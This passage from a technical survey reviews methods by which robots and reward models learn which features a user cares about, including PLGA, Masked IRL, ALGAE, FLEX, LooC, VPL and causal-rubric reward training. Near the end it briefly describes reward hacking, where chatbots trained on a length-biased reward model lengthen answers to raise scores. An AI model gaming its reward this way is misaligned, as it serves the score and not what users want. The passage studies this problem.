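4. It makes new masked images, this time giving GPT-4 the preference as well as the instruction. With "avoid electronics", the drill stays in the image, as would a laptop, but the shirt does not.
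5. The robot learns to imitate the demonstrations from the new images.

Suppose GPT-4 gives scores of 0.7 to avoiding electronics, 0.2 to avoiding hard objects and 0.1 to avoiding tools. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.80, which is low enough that the robot doesn't ask. With four equally likely proposals, the entropy is 1.39, so the robot asks. But with two equally likely proposals, the entropy is only 0.69, so the robot would pick one without asking and have at most an even chance of being right.

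GPT-4 is told that the trajectories differed but not how, so it would make the same proposals about a user who steered towards the drill. This does limited harm, because the mask only has to keep the drill visible, and the robot can learn from the demonstrations whether to approach or avoid it.

A harder problem is that the two demonstrations fit all three proposals equally well, so the choice of proposal depends on GPT-4's prior over what people usually avoid. The proposals differ on new objects, such as a laptop, which is electronic and hard but isn't a tool. The prompt is also written as if some preference caused the change, even if the user was just wandering.

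The masked image can't represent User B's rule. If B puts a blue mug on the low shelf and a red one on the high shelf, the system can detect the change, and GPT-4 might well propose colour as the reason. But the mask records only where the relevant objects are. If mugs of both colours are relevant, a red mug and a blue mug in the same place produce the same image, so the policy can't put them on different shelves.

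One variant of LGA would avoid this by giving the robot the original camera image along with the mask. Peng and colleagues call this the more conservative choice. In their tests with new colours and distracting objects, it still did better than ordinary imitation.

### Nine common preferences and 12 people

Peng and colleagues first tested PLGA in VIMA, the simulated robot arm from the DFA study, using a version of the method that involves no questions to the user. They made up nine hidden preferences, such as picking up only ripe tomatoes, not putting things on electronics, and sweeping food around a stove if the stove is hot. For each preference, a program supplied 20 demonstrations, half of them with the relevant feature present.

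Policies learned with PLGA tended to succeed more often than those learned with LGA or by ordinary imitation, but the difference was statistically significant for only four of the nine preferences. The researchers tested each policy on five scenes, so they could easily have missed real differences, and they claim only that the trend "softly supports" their hypothesis. They also chose preferences that most people share, so the experiment shows that GPT-4 can often recognize a common preference, which is easier than recognizing a personal one.

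The researchers also wrote three tasks about personal preferences, involving a favourite food, a preferred dish and a type of object to avoid. GPT-4's proposals had significantly higher entropy for these than for the nine common preferences (p = 0.005), which is necessary if high entropy is to trigger a question. But the researchers chose the entropy threshold of 1.0 after seeing these results, so it might work less well on other tasks.

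Twelve participants then read short background stories, such as one about expecting guests for dinner. In one condition they described their preferences in their own words, and in the other they corrected GPT-4's list of relevant features. They found describing their preferences less demanding, less frustrating and less rushed, but their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

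Policies based on the participants' descriptions also succeeded significantly more often than policies from LGA without any questions (p < 0.05). The researchers measured success by treating each participant's corrected list as the truth. They justified this partly by citing DFA as evidence that people can select the features that matter for a task, but the participants in DFA's pilot did this badly. Choosing dishes for a dinner party may be easier than working out what will affect a robot. If it isn't, the researchers were comparing one imperfect statement of a preference with another.

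This is one of the few studies of its kind in which participants expressed their own preferences. They stated these preferences rather than demonstrating them, so the study tests the robot's question and the new mask but not the step where the system detects a change in a person's behaviour.

The last test used Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. A human operator steered it over a shirt but around a drill on the way to a bin. After training, it avoided a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers, neither of which had appeared in the demonstrations. In a second task, the operator put a soda can in the recycling bin if there was one and in the trash otherwise. The test replaced the can with a water bottle. Peng and colleagues report that the policies completed both tasks "consistently" but give no success rates. The laptop result is encouraging, but a robot that had learned to avoid hard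 objects would also have passed.

### A relevance mask for the reward

PLGA uses a mask to remove information from a policy's input. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies a mask to a reward model and uses it to define a penalty rather than to remove information. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations.

One network, shared by all users, gives each state s a reward r(s | ℓ) that depends on the user's instruction ℓ. R(τ | ℓ) is the sum of these rewards along a trajectory τ. Under the model, the user demonstrates τ with probability proportional to exp R(τ | ℓ). This extends the Bradley–Terry formula from a choice between two clips to a choice among all possible trajectories. Training minimizes the loss L_IRL, which makes the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible.

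GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the state, and returns a relevance mask m, a list with a one for each component of the state that matters and a zero for each that doesn't. The full loss is

L = L_IRL + λ L_mask

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

where s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with a random number between 0 and 1 added to component j. The factor (1 − m_j) switches the penalty off for relevant components. Verma and Kambhampati's consistency penalty works in much the same way, but there the designer decided what to ignore, whereas here it depends on the instruction. The weight λ was 10 in simulation and 1 for a real robot.

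The experiments involve a robot arm handing over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. One instruction in the researchers' prompt is "Stay close to the table surface. Carry the cup upright." If GPT-4o follows the prompt's guidelines, it should produce this mask:

| Part of the state | Components | Marked relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper position | 3 | Height only |
| Gripper rotation | 9 | The one that measures how upright the cup is |
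| Person's position | 3 | None |
| Laptop's position | 3 | None |
| Table height | 1 | Yes |

The mask has three ones and 16 zeros. Suppose training adds 0.4 to one of the laptop's coordinates, and the state's reward falls from 2.0 to 1.7. This contributes 0.3 to the masking loss, or 3 after multiplying by λ = 10. If training changes the table's height instead, the loss adds no penalty, however much the reward changes.

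The 19 components don't include the mug's colour, so this model could not learn user B's rule from any instruction. They do include the laptop, but a user might not mention it if they think it's obvious that coffee should stay away from laptops. GPT-4o could then mask the laptop out, and only the demonstrations would show that it matters.

### Why a penalty tolerates wrong masks

A more direct approach is to multiply the state by the mask, which sets every component marked irrelevant to zero. If GPT-4o wrongly masks out the laptop, the reward can't depend on the laptop's position, and the earlier proof shows that more demonstrations won't help. Zero is also a possible coordinate, so masking gives the network a false position for the laptop instead of removing its position.

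With a penalty, the network still receives the laptop's true position. If the user's demonstrations go around the laptop, a reward that depends on it fits them better, and training trades off this improvement against the penalty. GPT-4o makes a mask for each demonstration, so it may leave the laptop out of one mask and include it in the next. After training, the reward model needs no masks, so new mask errors can't remove information from its input.

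This tolerance has limits because the penalty is proportional to the change in reward, like the first penalty in the earlier calculation. If GPT-4o masks the laptop out every time, a weak preference about it may have no effect on the reward. More demonstrations might eventually overcome the penalty, depending on how the researchers combined the two losses. In the printed formulas, L_IRL is a sum over demonstrations and L_mask is an average, so the demonstrations gain weight as they accumulate, but this doesn't happen if the code averages both, as is common.

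### Results with 242 simulated preferences

Hwang and colleagues built simulated users from five features of a trajectory: the mug's orientation and its distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each user has a weight of 1, −1 or 0 for each feature. This gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences but only 2⁵ − 1 = 31 sets of relevant features, excluding the user who cares about nothing. There are fewer sets because users who differ only in whether they want the mug close to the laptop or far from it need the same mask.

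The researchers trained the models on 40 preferences and fine-tuned them on 30 others. They measured each model's win rate, how often the learned reward ranks the better of two unseen trajectories higher. The main baseline was language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL), which uses the instruction as an input but has no mask.

Masked IRL did at least as well as LC-RL whether users cared about few features or many, and did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. To match it, LC-RL needed 4.7 times as much data on average, and deletion needed up to 33 per cent more. The abstract gives 4.7 as a maximum, not an average. It also reports an improvement of up to 15 per cent over earlier methods, but the results section doesn't repeat this figure, so the comparison behind it is unclear.

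Deletion and the penalty both beat LC-RL when the masks came from the simulated users' true preferences. With GPT-4o's masks, the penalty still beat LC-RL, but deletion did poorly, especially with more demonstrations. This is consistent with GPT-4o sometimes masking out components that mattered.

### When the instruction is vague

Real instructions are often incomplete, so Hwang and colleagues also tested commands such as "Stay away" and "Table". They had GPT-5 compare each demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and use the difference to complete the command. For example, if the arm rises unusually high above the table, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the table".

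GPT-5's suggestions included the correct instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. The next table shows how these suggestions affected GPT-4o's masks. Precision is the share of components marked relevant that are actually relevant, and recall is the share of relevant components that the mask keeps.

| Instruction given to GPT-4o | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Completed by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
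| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Recall falls slightly when the instruction is completed, contrary to the claim in the paper's caption that every measure improves. The drop is small enough to be noise. But recall is the more important measure for the user, because a missing component can hide something they care about, while an unnecessary one only makes learning less efficient.

GPT-4o missed nothing when the instructions were clear, which seems to undermine the explanation for deletion's poor results. But these figures come from only six preferences, each involving a single feature. GPT-4o may well miss more when an instruction covers four or five features.

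On new preferences, Masked IRL with completed instructions had a 21.4 per cent higher win rate than LC-RL with vague ones. The gap reflects both the mask and the clearer instructions, which also helped LC-RL. The researchers also trained on the most accurate of five rounds of GPT-5's suggestions, which they could identify only because they knew the right answers. A robot in someone's home would not know them.

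For the real-robot test, two experts guided an arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 assigned preferences. On preferences outside the training set, Masked IRL had a higher win rate than the competing methods. The researchers also had each model choose a trajectory from a recorded set and measured its regret, the true reward lost by not choosing the best one. With GPT-4o's masks, Masked IRL's regret was 44.8 per cent lower than LC-RL's, and with correct masks it was 59.4 per cent lower.

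Masked IRL's rewards also varied less when the researchers added noise to irrelevant components. Training penalizes almost exactly this variation, so the result mainly confirms that the penalty works on real data. As in the simulations, no one was teaching the robot their own preference.

### What people leave unsaid

When people explain a choice, they tend to mention what mattered and leave out the rest. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses these omissions as evidence about what a person ignores. The user compares two items and names the features that decided the choice. The system assumes that the unmentioned features didn't matter, swaps them between the two items in every possible combination, and labels each new pair with the user's original choice.

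Suppose user A prefers a blue mug on the low shelf to a red mug on the high shelf and gives the shelf as the reason. The system adds a second comparison, in which A prefers a red mug on the low shelf to a blue mug on the high one. If the mugs differed in five features that A didn't mention, a single answer would yield 2⁵ − 1 = 31 extra comparisons.

But a person may also leave out a feature because it was the same for both items. If user B compares a red mug on the high shelf with a red mug on the low one, B chooses the first mug and gives the shelf as the reason. A system that concluded that B never cares about colour could repaint both mugs blue and keep B's answer, which would then be wrong. Peng and colleagues considered this approach but more cautiously chose to swap only the values in the comparison, which here means harmlessly swapping red for red.

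B would still have a problem, because the reward model adds up a separate score for each feature. A blue mug on the low shelf and a red mug on the high shelf must then have the same combined score as a blue mug on the high shelf and a red mug on the low one, since both totals contain the same four feature scores. Under B's reward, the first pair totals 2 and the second totals 0. The model could represent B's rule only if somebody had defined "on the right shelf for its colour" as a feature. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences don't break down into preferences about individual features.

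In tests on simulated users choosing mushrooms with six features, such as smell and texture, the method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning. Its advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered. The method also did better with real people's descriptions of their flight preferences, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features.

In an online study, 36 people judged mushrooms using reward functions the researchers gave them. One group of 12 only compared mushrooms, a second also compared them feature by feature, and a third also described which features mattered. The third group's answers produced the most accurate rewards overall. This group did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than the first, but with only 12 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

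Explanations need not refer to a fixed list of features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a method that pairs each preference with a free-form reason to make the reward model rely less on spurious cues.

### Adding a feature that the robot lacks

LGA and Masked IRL start with more information than the task requires and narrow it down. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ALGAE, which instead starts with too few features and adds more.

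The robot learns a weight for each feature it has, computes the best trajectory according to those weights, and compares it with the user's demonstration. If the two differ too much, GPT-4o receives both trajectories, names one feature that could explain the difference, and writes code to compute that feature. The robot then learns new weights and repeats the comparison.

Adding a feature to a reward removes an invariance, which DFA cannot do. If B's robot considers only the shelf, it can't reproduce all of B's demonstrations, and this mismatch leads GPT-4o to propose another feature. GPT-4o might propose colour, although B's rule again requires a feature that combines colour and shelf.

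In simple grid worlds, ALGAE found the missing feature and scored at least 0.99, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible trajectory and 1 the best. A harder test used a simulated arm carrying coffee. For tests in which the arm had to reach a new goal, the table compares ALGAE with a method in which the language model proposes all the features and weights at once, without seeing a demonstration.

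| What the simulated user cared about | ALGAE | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Height above the table | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Keeping the cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Distance from the person | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The two methods tied on distance from the person, although the paper claims an advantage for ALGAE on every feature. The scores are averages over three runs, and some have standard errors above 0.1. ALGAE also did better in three tasks with a Spot robot, where the language model alone tended to include the robot's position relative to every object in the scene.

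In the simulations, Peng and colleagues decided when to stop adding features by comparing the two trajectories on the true features, which a real robot would not have access to. For a real robot, they suggest having the user judge whether it is behaving as desired. They also concede that ALGAE works only if the language model's priors match the behaviour the user wants.

ALGAE cannot remove a feature it added by mistake. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses this with FLEX, which can add, broaden or remove features each time the user types a correction. For example, after the user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds distance from the laptop as a feature, broadens it to distance from all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl.

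In seven simulated scenarios that required different combinations of these edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, while ALGAE scored between 0.59 and 1.00. In separate tests, GPT-4o erred in 8.6 per cent of trials when adding features, 5.7 per cent when broadening them and 3.8 per cent when removing them. Wrongly removing a feature is the kind of deletion that Masked IRL avoids, although a later correction could restore the feature.

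Twelve people corrected a simulated arm and rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for understanding what they meant (p = 0.006). The researchers assigned the preferences that participants worked towards, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

### The user's share and the language model's share

The methods differ in how much they ask of the user and how much they leave to a language model.

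| Method | What the user provides | What the language model decides |
|---|---|---|
| LGA | Demonstrations and an instruction | Which objects are relevant to the instruction |
| PLGA | The same, plus a description of the preference if the robot asks | Why the user's behaviour changed, and which objects that reason covers |
| Masked IRL | Demonstrations and an instruction | Which parts of the state matter, and what a vague instruction means |
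| Pragmatic Feature Preferences | Comparisons and the features that decided them | Which features the user's words refer to |
| ALGAE | Demonstrations | Which missing feature explains the user's behaviour |
| FLEX | Demonstrations and corrections | Which features to add, broaden or remove |

Pragmatic Feature Preferences relies least on assumptions about people in general, because the language model only has to translate the user's own explanation, but the user has to explain every comparison. ALGAE relies on such assumptions most, since the user only demonstrates the task and the language model supplies all the explanations. How much Masked IRL has to assume depends on the instruction, since "Stay away" leaves much more to guess than "Stay away from the laptop."

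*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) is about directing preference questions at underspecified features, those that the user's teaching conveyed poorly. It assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features, and mentions a language model as one way to obtain it.

Users with common preferences benefit most from these guesses. The FLEX paper acknowledges that a language model's common sense works well for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. The PLGA paper by Peng and colleagues also notes that internet text doesn't represent people's preferences worldwide.

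PLGA can miss the unusual preferences its question to the user is meant to catch, because it decides whether to ask based on entropy, which measures how evenly GPT-4 spreads its confidence rather than how likely GPT-4 is to be wrong. Suppose a user avoids the drill only because it belongs to a neighbour. If GPT-4 gives 0.9 to avoiding electronics and 0.1 to avoiding hard objects, the entropy is 0.33, so the robot doesn't ask and starts avoiding the user's own laptop.

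## Keeping every factor and choosing the invariances for each user

A wrong guess about what a user ignores does less damage if the robot still has the information. One way to keep it is to train an encoder, the network that turns an input into a representation, to preserve every factor on a list. The factors to ignore can then be chosen later. Researchers developed this approach for photographs, where the conflict was between tasks rather than people. For example, ignoring an object's orientation can make the object easier to recognize, but estimating its pose requires knowing the orientation.

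### Contrastive learning from altered images

Contrastive learning trains an encoder on photographs that nobody has labeled. The system makes two randomly altered copies of a photograph, called views, and trains the network to recognize that they belong together. Let q and k⁺ be the representations of the two views, and let each k⁻ be the representation of a different photograph. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

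L = −log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / (exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ)) ]

The product q·k is large when two representations are similar, and the constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. This is the Bradley–Terry formula extended to many candidates, with similarity as the score.

If the two views differ in hue, the network can lower the loss by ignoring hue. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how much such an invariance, fixed by the designer, can reduce accuracy on a later task. They trained a standard contrastive method, MoCo, on about 125,000 photographs, froze the encoder, and trained a simple classifier to identify which of four orientations a photograph was in. It was right 61.1 per cent of the time. When they added random rotation to the alterations used to train the encoder, accuracy fell to 43.3 per cent,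 compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

### One embedding space for each factor

Their remedy, leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC), adds several small networks, or heads, to a shared encoder. Each head produces its own representation, known as an embedding space. With two alterations, colour and rotation, there are three spaces: one ignores both factors, one keeps only colour, and one keeps only rotation. For a photograph of a mug, training works as follows:

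1. The system makes a first view with a random hue and a random rotation.
2. It makes three more views. One has a new hue and a new rotation, one has the first view's hue but a new rotation, and one has the first view's rotation but a new hue.
3. In the space that ignores both factors, the first view has to match the view in which both are new.
4. In the colour space, the first view has to match the view with the same hue. Views of the same mug in other hues count as mismatches, as do all other photographs.
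5. The rotation space works in the same way, with the angle in place of the hue.

All the heads take their input from the shared encoder, so the encoder has to keep both factors for the heads to succeed. When rotation was one of the alterations, the classifier on LooC's shared encoder identified orientation 65.2 per cent of the time, more often than the classifier on the encoder that had never learned to ignore rotation. It recognized objects 80.2 per cent of the time, compared with 81.0 per cent for the original MoCo.

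Xiao and colleagues also tested tasks in which colour matters, such as telling 1,010 species apart. LooC with its heads combined scored 46.1 per cent, ten points more than MoCo. Most of that gap probably comes from the additional heads and alterations, because when they gave MoCo the same ones, the gap was 2.5 points (45.9 against 43.4).

A further test shows why it still matters which factors a task uses. Adding the colour space to the space that ignores every factor raised species accuracy from 38.5 to 42.9 per cent. But adding the texture space lowered accuracy on artificially corrupted photographs from 48.0 to 44.1 per cent, because the classifier relied on texture that the corruption had damaged. User A faces the same risk with an encoder that keeps every factor.

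Zhang and Ma (2022), in *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning*, object that LooC's shared encoder still has the usual invariances, regardless of its heads. The orientation result is evidence against this for rotation, but Xiao and colleagues report no equally direct test for colour. Zhang and Ma instead train different depths of the encoder to ignore different factors, so that the less important invariances affect only the deepest layers.

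### A setting that each task adjusts

LooC offers a fixed set of spaces. *Amortised Invariance Learning for Contrastive Self-Supervision* (Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues, 2023) replaces this set with an adjustable setting. Its encoder h(x; i) takes an image x and a list i of K numbers between 0 and 1, one per factor, where 1 means "ignore this factor" and 0 means "keep it". For each training batch, the system draws a random list of zeros and ones, applies only the alterations marked 1, and trains with the contrastive loss.

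For a new task, the researchers freeze the encoder and fit the setting together with a readout Φ, a set of weights that turns the representation into an answer:

(i\*, Φ\*) = the i and Φ that minimize (1/n) Σⱼ loss(Φ·h(xⱼ; i), yⱼ)

where yⱼ is the correct answer for example j. Every number in the setting starts at 0.5, and training moves it in whichever direction reduces the error. "Amortised" means that the expensive training happens once and every later task shares the cost.

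The setting changes what the encoder ignores. Chavhan and colleagues compared the encoder's representations of photographs with those of greyscale copies. The similarity (maximum 1) was 0.82 when they set the encoder to ignore appearance and 0.35 when they set it to ignore spatial changes.

They then tried ten tasks, three of locating points on faces or bodies and seven of recognizing objects, species or textures. Their method averaged 72.7, compared with 67.8 for MoCo and 71.5 for MoCo with its encoder retrained on each task for a similar length of time. The gains were largest for locating points. On one set of faces the score rose from 61 to 82, but on a standard object-recognition test it fell from 84.6 to 81.3. With a transformer, a different kind of network, retraining the encoder did slightly better on average (74.1 against 73.7).

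Training the adjustable encoder took 5.07 GPU-days, compared with 2.9 for one ordinary encoder and 92.8 for 32 of them, one for each combination of five invariances. Training it also took more than three times as much memory as training an ordinary encoder. A designer who expects to need only one or two combinations would do better to train a separate encoder for each.

Later work has mostly looked for better ways to keep both kinds of information in one network. A representation is equivariant to a factor if it changes in a predictable way when the factor changes. *seq-JEPA* (2025) learns separate invariant and equivariant representations in one model, and *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) coordinates what the two kinds of learning share so that the model doesn't learn the same features twice. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant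 Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) keeps the usual invariance training on the final representation but encourages equivariance at an intermediate layer, so user B's reward might have to be computed from that layer. *LieAugmenter* (2025) instead learns which alterations suit a task. All four papers are about differences between tasks.

### From tasks to people

In principle, a robot could treat each user as a task. The answers yⱼ would be the user's choices between pairs of behaviours, and the loss would be Bradley–Terry. The encoder would stay frozen, so a new user would need only a setting and a readout.

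The main difficulty is the number of labels needed. *HyperInvariances* (Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper, fitted settings to images of coloured, rotated characters. To predict rotation, the encoder should keep rotation (a setting of 0) and ignore colour (a setting of 1). With ten examples of each of seven angles, the fitted settings were 0.35 for rotation and 0.75 for colour. With 20 examples of each, they were 0.06 and 0.88. So about 70 labels were enough to get the direction right. But a label that picks one of seven angles can carry up to 2.8 bits of information, while a choice between two behaviours carries at most one, so a user might have to make about 200 choices to supply as much.

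The 2023 experiments also included tests with only five or 25 labels. On two of the four recognition datasets, the average fitted settings were 0.50 and 0.49, almost unchanged from their starting values. Accuracy on one of these still rose from 31.7 to 37.4 per cent with five labels. The improvement presumably came from the encoder rather than from choosing invariances, unless the settings moved in opposite directions in different trials and cancelled out in the average.

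The paper's mathematical guarantee gives a similar picture. Its bound on the error for new examples includes a term for the cost of choosing among |I| possible settings:

3M √( ln(|I|/δ) / 2n )

where M is the largest possible loss, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and n is the number of labels. With five factors, |I| is 32. If M is 1 and δ is 0.05, the term is 0.12 for 2,000 labels but 1.2 for 20, which is more than the largest possible loss and so guarantees nothing. A user's setting could still be right after 20 answers, but this theorem gives no reason to expect it.

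A fitted setting also doesn't reliably show what a person ignores. For the same bird-species task, the two numbers were 0.79 and 0.77 with one network and 0 and 0.66 with the other. They reflect what helped a particular encoder predict accurately, so a robot shouldn't present them to its owner as a list of preferences.

Finally, the method needs a way to alter each factor. A program can easily change a photograph's hue, but to vary a robot's route, it would have to generate a different run that still completes the task.

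### One encoder for A and B

Suppose that A and B use the same encoder and have identical settings for everything except colour. Let s be 1 for a mug on the low shelf and −1 for the high shelf, and let c be 1 for a blue mug and −1 for a red one. The product s·c is then 1 when the mug follows B's rule and −1 when it doesn't. The encoder supplies both s and s·c, but multiplies s·c by 1 − i, where i is the colour setting:

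h(x; i) = (s, (1 − i)·s·c)

To keep the example small, let A and B also share a readout with weights 1 and 2. The reward is

R(x; i) = s + 2(1 − i)·s·c

and the low shelf's score minus the high shelf's is 2 + 4(1 − i)c.

| Colour setting i | Blue mug, low minus high | Red mug, low minus high | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right for A) | 2 | 2 | Puts every mug low |
| 0.5 (the start) | 4 | 0 | Puts blue mugs low, undecided on red |
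| 0 (right for B) | 6 | −2 | Puts blue mugs low and red mugs high |

Changing one number switches between A's reward and B's. User C would have the same setting as B but would need a readout weight of −2 instead of 2.

A few answers can also mislead the robot. Suppose its first question is about a blue mug, and A and B both choose the low shelf. A lower colour setting makes that answer more probable, so fitting moves the setting below 0.5 for both users, and the robot starts putting A's red mugs on the high shelf. A first question about a red mug would have distinguished A from B. Fitting a separate readout for each user would make the problem worse, because in the transformer version a readout has 768 weights per output, and the same few answers would have to determine them all.

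### A code inferred from a few answers

Another approach gives each user a code, a short list of numbers with no assigned meanings, which a network infers from the user's answers. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, call theirs VPL. The code z becomes a second input to the reward, so R(x, z) replaces R(x) in the Bradley–Terry formula. A second network q reads several comparisons from one user and returns a probability distribution for that user's code. Training maximizes

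average of log P(chosen ≻ rejected | z) − β × KL( q(z | the user's answers) ‖ p(z) )

with z drawn from q. The KL term measures how far the inferred distribution is from a standard bell curve p(z), and β sets its weight. This discourages the network from giving each user an arbitrary code that merely memorizes their answers. There is no explicit invariance set. If A's code works properly, R(x, z) simply doesn't change when somebody repaints a mug.

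*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) gives an argument for modelling the user. Let p be the probability that a given user prefers the first of two options. A system that doesn't know which user it is serving can satisfy at most a fraction max(average p, 1 − average p) of users. A system that does know can satisfy the average of max(p, 1 − p), which is never smaller. For a red mug, A always prefers the low shelf and B never does, so p is 1 for A and 0 for B, and knowing the user raises the fraction satisfied from one half to 1.

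Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on text comparisons made by simulated users. The table gives the percentage of choices each reward model predicted correctly, with GPT-2 as the language model. The middle column shows results for the method by Siththaranjan and colleagues that learns a range of scores.

| Simulated users | Single pooled reward | Range of scores | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two who rank pets differently, on the pairs they disagree about | 63 | 71 | 100 |
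| Two who value helpfulness or honesty | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Four who each value a different quality | 53 | 53 | 61 |

One of their robot simulations is close to the case of A and B. Some simulated users sort kitchen objects by function and others by an attribute such as material, and VPL could infer which to use. Its accuracy depended on how many answers it had. In a separate test, choosing the most informative questions gave the same performance with half as many. The red-mug question in the example above is an informative question of this kind.

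VPL's raw scores had very different scales for different codes. To train the policy, the best version of VPL therefore replaced each raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer that outcome to others in the data. This is a Borda count for one user, so it doesn't mix A's wishes with B's.

The language experiments needed only two to eight answers per user, far fewer than the fitted settings did. But the test users were of the same few types as the training users, so the network only had to recognize a user's type rather than learn a new preference. The researchers also removed pairs on which all users agreed and drew the questions from a fixed pool. They name the lack of realistic data from diverse users as a key limitation.

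Sometimes the reward model ignores the code. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL could revert to a single shared reward, especially when each user gave few answers and the reward model was powerful. They create an opposite for every user by reversing all of that user's choices, and train the two codes to point in opposite directions. This helps to keep the direction of a preference in the code. But user B's opposite is user C, who cares about the same factors, so the reversal adds no example of a user who ignores colour.

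In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) use a more structured reward, a weighted average of several shared rewards. A network infers each user's weights, and how uncertain those weights are, from a small set of answers. They report that the method beat VPL and other personalized methods on three datasets, for both familiar and new users. But the weights are always positive, so B and C need separate shared rewards, and A always gives some weight to both. A's reward ignores colour only if those contributions happen to cancel.

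*VISTA* (2026) combines Kim and Kim's reversed users with a step similar to fitting an invariance setting. After a shared network infers a user's code from survey answers, the system adjusts the code for another 100 steps to fit those answers better, keeping the rest of the model fixed. This can help users whose codes the network infers poorly, if the fixed part of the model can represent their preferences.

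### What no code can restore

That condition limits what user codes can do. A reward with a user code z has the form R(x, z) = f(φ(x), z), where φ is the shared encoder. If φ has discarded colour, repainting a mug changes neither input to f, so the earlier impossibility argument holds for every z. The code can select only among colour-blind rewards, and B's reward isn't one of them. Even if B told the robot "I sort by colour" and the robot encoded that perfectly in z, it would still give red and blue mugs the same score on each shelf.

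The network that infers the code may also fail. If it uses the same encoder to process B's answers, it can't distinguish B from C, or from someone who answers at random.

The same limit applies to the other designs. An invariance setting can restore only the factors that varied with it during training. Xiao and colleagues applied random mirror flips in every one of LooC's spaces, so no head was trained to distinguish a handle that points left from one that points right. In the method of Lee and colleagues, the shared rewards are fixed before a new user arrives. If none of them depends on colour, no choice of weights will make their average depend on it.

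An encoder often discards a factor only partly. A classifier using the MoCo encoder trained to ignore rotation still identified orientation with 43.3 per cent accuracy, well above chance. Before anyone uses the robot, a designer can run the same kind of test for colour by freezing the encoder and training a simple classifier to tell red mugs from blue ones. If the classifier fails, a more powerful one might still find traces of colour, but a robot learning from a few dozen of B's answers probably would not.

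## Length and style in reward models for language

Chatbot designers face the same choice over the length and formatting of answers. Suppose A, B and C use a chatbot. A cares only whether an answer is correct, B also wants it short, and C also wants it long. Length is a nuisance factor for A but a signal factor for B and C. Researchers who try to make reward models for text more robust usually treat length as a nuisance for everybody.

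### How reward models come to favour long answers

A reward model for text scores an answer given the prompt it answers, and it can use any feature that correlates with people's choices. Suppose the longer answer won 60 per cent of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model whose only input was length would score the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. The comparisons alone don't show whether longer answers won because they contained more facts, because hurried raters took length as a sign of effort, or because many raters were like C.

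The usual design of reward models makes such shortcuts easy to learn. Designers typically take a chatbot's network and add a single layer that turns its representation into a score (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*). If that representation already encodes length and tone, the new layer can use them directly.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example with two explanations of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct, while the other is longer, uses bold text, and invents an "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the false explanation slightly higher (−3.03 against −3.05).

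The same bias appears on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. FsfairX picked the right answer 95 per cent of the time when it was the longer of the two, but only 78 per cent of the time when it was the shorter. Another reward model, GRM, showed almost no gap, at 89.9 and 89.3 per cent. On maths problems, Yang and colleagues found that the existing reward models they tested gave lower scores to longer solutions.

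A small bias toward length can have a larger effect once a chatbot learns from the scores, because the chatbot can raise its score by writing more instead of writing better. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what people wanted. When Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to choose training examples for two chatbots, the chatbots' answers became 20 and 28 per cent longer.

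### Causal rubrics

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, propose a method called Crome that avoids having to list the shortcuts. They divide the attributes of an answer A to a question Q into causal attributes C(A), such as factual accuracy and relevance, and spurious attributes SP(A), such as length and formatting. They assume that the true reward has the form

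R\*(Q, A) = f\*(Q, C(A))

which makes every spurious attribute a nuisance factor. Crome then works as follows:

1. A large language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the causal attributes.
2. The language model rewrites answers to make one causal attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible. For example, it might put a factual error into a correct answer about leaves. The training label favours the better version.
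3. The system takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and places each pair under an unrelated question, such as how to boil an egg. Neither answer is any use there, so the label is a tie.
4. The system keeps only those new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.
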